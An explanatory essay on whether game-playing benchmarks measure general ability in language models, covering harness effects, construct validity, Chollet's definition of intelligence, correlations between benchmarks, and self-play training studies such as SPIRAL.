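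The best argument for testing a whole system is OpenAI's reply to ARC Prize that nobody uses a model without such help. A model also can't play a game without some kind of harness, because someone has to decide how often to send a screenshot, how long a key press lasts and what happens when the record gets too long. A standard setting can favour one model over another, as the compaction limits did in Epoch AI's board-game test.

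Giving every model the same harness makes a comparison fair only in a limited sense, because the ranking can depend on the harness. In *lmgame-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Candy Crush score without aids, but with aids it came behind o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-R1 had no score without aids because it can't read images). A single ranking therefore can't describe the models on their own. It is better to test several models in several harnesses and report the result for every combination. The cost is a serious obstacle for a 400-hour playthrough, but much less so for a single gym or puzzle level.

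### When the model writes the player

The model and the harness are harder to separate when the model writes the software. Voyager's programs controlled a character for one task at a time, and GPT-4 chose each new task. Heatz, the winner of the PokéAgent Challenge, used a language model to divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The finished player was fast because it no longer had to wait for a language model to respond. Its 40-minute time is evidence that the language model could break down the task and program a first solution, but the training also contributed to the speed.

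A program may also only repeat a recording, like the one the ARC Prize Foundation released for its public games. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, 2026) describes an agent that stores one successful series of taps and keystrokes for each task in a test and replays it blindly. If the tasks never change, this agent can outscore the model that made the recordings, since it replays only the successes. SpeedrunBench explicitly requires such a recording, and the skill lies in finding it. In a test of general play, moving one enemy might be enough to reveal that a program is replaying a recording.

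In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that work across many games. The programs use tree search, which tries out possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. Each program combines a search method that is the same for every game with information about one game, such as a formula for judging a position. The system picks a program that has done well, has a language model change the code, tests the result in matches and stores the score. For games with hidden cards, it also checks that the code doesn't read them.

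A good search method can look bad when it relies on a poor formula, and a mediocre one can benefit from a good formula, much as a model can benefit from its harness. The researchers separate the two by combining the same game knowledge with the new search method and with a standard one. If *F* is the average result with the new method, *F*₀ the result with the standard one and *U* the best possible result, the new method's score is

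(*F* − *F*₀) / (*U* − *F*₀)

within limits of −1 and 1. If the standard method averages 0.2 out of a possible 1 and the new one 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, because the new method has gained half of what was left to gain. Someone comparing Pokémon harnesses could do the same by keeping the model fixed and measuring each harness against a standard one.

Li and colleagues tested the search methods against 15 established methods on more than 400 games, including many that had not been used in development. The method they studied most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. They had picked it because it was the most consistent, which makes the approach look a little better than it is, but methods from separate runs of the system also ranked near the top. Because the methods succeeded on unseen games, they cannot just be recordings of earlier play. Their success is evidence that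 language models can design good search algorithms when a system runs thousands of test matches for them. The language model takes no part in the matches, so these results do not show how well it would play if it had to choose the moves without running any code.

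## Whether game skill tracks or improves other abilities

To find out whether a model that plays games well is good at anything else, researchers need more than a leaderboard of game scores. They can compare many models' game scores with their results on other tests, or train a model on games and see what else improves.

### What a valid test has to show

Psychologists developed the standards for construct validity because they can't observe traits such as intelligence or personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, including agreement with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and weaker agreement with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A game meant to measure planning, for example, should rank models much as a scheduling test does, and less as a vocabulary test does.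 If it agrees equally well with both, it may only be measuring how large or recent each model is.

Few test designers check whether skill at their test tracks other abilities. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates.

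The review also recommends controlling for side tasks that affect the score. In games, these can affect it more than the main task does. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of characters, 3.7% when it saw pictures, and 0.3% when it read the game's original text, which lists every cell by its coordinates. The rules and the planning they require were the same in all three formats, though each figure averages only five playthroughs.

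### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) made the more basic objection that skill at a game need not be a sign of intelligence. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected a strong chess program to need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because human players use them. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by other means, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was useful beyond similar board games.

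Chollet argues that we can infer intelligence from good chess in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. A machine's developers can instead produce skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well without being able to learn another. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but when the public got access to it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

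Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If one player masters a new card game in ten rounds and another needs 10,000, they end up with the same skill, but the first has shown far more intelligence by this definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither makes skill alone better evidence of intelligence.

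The formula is hard to apply to a language model because nobody outside the company that trained it knows the denominator. If all the text a model was trained on counts as experience, the amount is enormous and includes an unknown share about games. One can instead treat the trained model as the starting point, much as one takes an adult's upbringing for granted, and measure how much play it needs to master a new game. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting actions. This measure is usable but leaves out how efficiently the model acquired its initial knowledge.

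Defenders of games as tests reply that language models, unlike Deep Blue, were not built for the game. This answers the charge of narrowness, since the same model can also write letters and debug programs, but not the charge that developers trained it specifically for the game. A broad system could contain many skills that its developers trained separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. The reply is strongest for games that were unknown to both the model and its developers, which is what Chollet recommends for tests of general ability.

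### A single scale for many tests

If one ability lies behind many tests, a model's results on some of them should predict its results on the rest. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the underlying statistical model, which puts each language model's capability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

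score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* is the steepness of the curve for that benchmark. Only differences between values have meaning, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an invented benchmark with *D* = 150 and *k* = 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 88%. If the model at 160 scored only 60%, it would be worse at this benchmark than its other results suggest.

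Epoch AI publishes this comparison for EBR-bench, its test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Models above the curve play the game better than their general capability implies. A model's distance from the curve can depend on the set-up as well as its ability, because the compaction limit alone can change a model's score considerably.

The games and the index also agree partly because the index includes games. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks has 59 entries, among them Chess Puzzles, EBR-bench, Mystery Game Puzzles and BALROG. These four can't have much influence on the index score of a model with dozens of benchmark results, but a single game could matter a great deal for a model with only four, the minimum the index accepts.

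Epoch AI also analysed an earlier set of 39 benchmarks without assuming a single ability. It looked for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and the main benchmarks in it all had positive weights. BALROG's weight was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science and 0.23 for one of software repairs. Models that did well at BALROG's games therefore tended to do well at science and programming too. This is convergent evidence, but it hardly shows that games measure anything distinctive, because BALROG scores followed much the same pattern as scores on the other tests.

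A second, weaker pattern separated Claude models from the rest. Tests of computer use and office work had positive weights, as did a test based on Factorio, a game about building automated factories, while tests of advanced mathematics and vision had negative weights. Factorio scores therefore correlated with a different set of abilities than BALROG scores did, and neither test can represent games in general. Ying and colleagues would avoid this problem by sampling widely from the games people play.

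Analyses without games also tend to find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. But the same study finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors and one that found a single factor. The number of factors evidently depends on which tests and models the researchers include.

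### Why newer models are better at everything

Scores on two tests can rise together simply because models improve over time. In this invented example, two models come out each year:

| Model | Year | Game score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Game and math scores have a correlation of 0.92 across all six models, but in every year the better player scores lower in math. The correlation would therefore badly mislead someone choosing between E and F.

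Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about benchmarks that span long periods, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. This small gap is only weak evidence that tests in different fields measure separate abilities. The individual correlations are uncertain, because some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

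Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such numbers. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tests, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. The Claude pattern slightly supports the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual still follow the general trend. A newly invented game is an obvious candidate, although outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen.

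Comparing models of about the same age removes much of the effect of time. For the ten models whose ARC-AGI results from July to November 2026 appear earlier, the rank correlation between the older puzzles and the newer games is 0.84, although even this comparison mixes harnesses. Several of these models did well on the puzzles but badly on the games, so rankings can match closely even when performance differs enormously. In Google's Game Arena, by contrast, the chess and poker rankings hardly matched.

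### Word games and cognitive tests

Skill at a game might instead track particular abilities. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on word games from clembench, two large question-and-answer benchmarks, and tests of 11 abilities. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the games and the question benchmarks. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games, while planning was more closely related to the question benchmarks.

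These results are plausible for conversational games, where a player has to keep track of what a partner has said. But eight models form only 28 pairs, and about 23 of those pairs must be in the same order on both tests to reach the usual significance threshold. A correlation with 23 matching pairs would therefore count as significant, while a nearly identical one with 22 would not. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They also had the models answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have changed how the abilities relate to one another.

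The games reportedly separated models more clearly than the question benchmarks did. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, at about 70 billion parameters each, had similar benchmark results but differed widely on several games. The games are therefore more sensitive to differences between models, but those differences are not necessarily in reasoning. Clembench's overall score also depends on following the format, though all eight models had scored above 70% on an instruction-following test.

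A weak correlation is equally hard to interpret, because noise lowers it. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of two tests, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.9, but the tests used to measure them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.60. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that even well-written prompts can make game results vary by more than one standard deviation. The near-zero correlations between Super Mario Bros. and tests of language and programming in *lmgame-Bench* may therefore reflect erratic scores as much as a separate ability.

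### Theorems and Minecraft

The abilities of models in late 2026 are hard to measure on a single scale. AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. But none of the four leading models that Xie and colleagues tested could finish a stage of Minecraft using only the screen, keyboard and mouse, though children can play the early parts of the game with the same controls.

Part of the contrast arises because some of the proofs came from models that the companies have not released, so the model that is best at mathematics and the one that plays badly are not always the same. A mathematical problem also arrives as text and doesn't change while the model thinks. Claude did far better in Minecraft with text descriptions and ready-made actions, and GPT-6 Astra did far better at Aggarwal and Welleck's small games when the games paused while it thought. Much of the failure therefore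 came from problems with perception and speed. This makes it hard to infer weak mathematical reasoning from failure at such a game, or skill at the game from a proof.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the Epoch Capabilities Index to four axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so a single difficulty score can't be right for both.

### SPIRAL and training by self-play

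Correlations can't show whether practice at games improves anything else. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training language models, each playing against itself, on Tic-Tac-Toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, which has only three cards and one round of betting. Each model received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward for individual moves. Reinforcement learning then made the reasoning and moves that had led to wins more likely.

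Self-play keeps the opponent at the right level, but some roles are easier than others. The researchers therefore kept a running average *b* of the reward for each role in each game, and trained on

*A* = *R* − *b*

where *R* is the result of the game. If the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe averages 0.2, a win in that role counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on other tests fell from 44% to 40%.

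Liu and colleagues then gave the models six mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores over the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
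| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from playing three tiny games is remarkable. Other controls show that the gain depended on the opponent. The model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moved at random, and it improved less when trained against a fixed model from Google or Mistral than through self-play.

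The models that gained most were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had learned from the worked solutions of a strong reasoner, gained only 1.4. This suggests that playing games mostly taught the base models to use abilities they already had, for example by reasoning at length and then committing to an answer. Qwen3-4B-Base had very basic things to learn, since before training it won 17.5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a random player won 24.5%.

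The variety of games also mattered little. Training only on Kuhn Poker, a three-card game with little strategy to learn, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.4 points to 43.4, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from training on all three games.

Liu and colleagues offer the more ambitious explanation that the models learned ways of thinking from the games and applied them to mathematics. A player holding the jack, the lowest card, can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which is certain to lose two, and a mathematician also works through cases. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for shared patterns of reasoning, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar frequencies of case-by-case analysis don't show that it came from the games,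 since a model that reasons at greater length will probably consider more cases in both.

### Gains that come from something else

Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained models on mathematics with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved noticeably on a well-known test, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got worse. The study attributes much of the Qwen model's apparent progress to recall of test material and adaptation to the prompt format. SPIRAL shows a similar gap between Qwen and Llama. But SPIRAL used newer Qwen models, and training against random opponents gave no such boost, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

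A measured gain can also come from how the scoring program reads answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before this training and put the letter B in a formatted box afterward. Both answers were right, but a scoring program that looked only in the box marked the first wrong. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the usual scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that accepted either style found a gain of 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain was a change in format. The share was 77% when other language models read the full answers. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format.

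Lyu did not test models trained on games, but the result suggests that SPIRAL's gains on multiple-choice tests may partly come from learning the answer format. Octothinker improved by 18.5 and 11.7 points on the two multiple-choice tests, which account for almost half of its average gain. For Qwen3-4B-Base they account for only a quarter, and Liu and colleagues had given the untrained Qwen models worked examples on those tests, which should have shown them the format. The mathematics gains are probably less affected by format, since on the two free-form mathematics tests that Lyu checked, both versions of the models already boxed nearly all their answers and the format effect was close to zero.

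### Later experiments

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared training on games with training on more usual material, which SPIRAL had not done. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested the models on 3,100 generated puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
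|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Each kind of training ran once, and a second run might reverse so small a lead. The comparison also favoured games, because each game task could generate endless new situations while the mathematics problems stayed the same. The model trained on mathematics improved quickly on its problems and then levelled off.

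The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, since it extends to puzzles that aren't games. On those, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.1% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Part of this gain may come from finishing more answers within the limit. Across all the puzzles, the untrained model scored 44.1% at that limit and 54.2% with twice as many tokens, about the same as the game-trained model's 53.3% at the lower limit. But the game-trained model still led by 7.4 points at 32,000 tokens, where running out of tokens should matter much less.

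The gain disappeared on harder tests outside the puzzle collection. Accuracy on competition mathematics went from 78.55% to 78.42%. The share of software problems solved fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one test and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but neither change is statistically clear. The games and the model differed from those in SPIRAL, so this isn't a replication, but the result fits the pattern of small gains for models that already reason well. *lmgame-Bench* also found no improvement in school mathematics in its training experiment.

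*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds a search procedure that ranks possible moves, and trains the model on the ranked moves and their consequences. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The benefit varied between models and depended on how they used written reasoning.

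SPIRAL started from the same model and appears to have used the same six mathematics tests, but its average score for the untrained model works out at 32.4, more than eight points higher than the later study's. This difference, presumably due to prompts or scoring, is about two-thirds of the later study's 12.5-point gain. Comparisons within each study are still meaningful, but the later study's trained score of 36.6 is only 4.2 points above SPIRAL's untrained score.

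### Training on games and testing with games

Even if training on games improves reasoning, game scores may not measure reasoning. In SPIRAL's control with a fixed opponent, the model went from winning none of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than that of the model trained by self-play. The self-play model won about half its games against a recent copy of itself throughout training, so its win rate did not reflect its larger improvement in reasoning.

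A direct test would be to train many copies of a model on different games and check whether the copies that improve most at unfamiliar games also improve most at mathematics. If they did, performance on unfamiliar games would be a good indicator of how much the training had improved reasoning beyond games. A high score on the practised games would still be a poor indicator because, as Chollet argues, practice can raise skill at a task without improving general ability. So if developers train models on games because it works, scores on similar games will become weaker evidence of general reasoning, even if the models do reason better.
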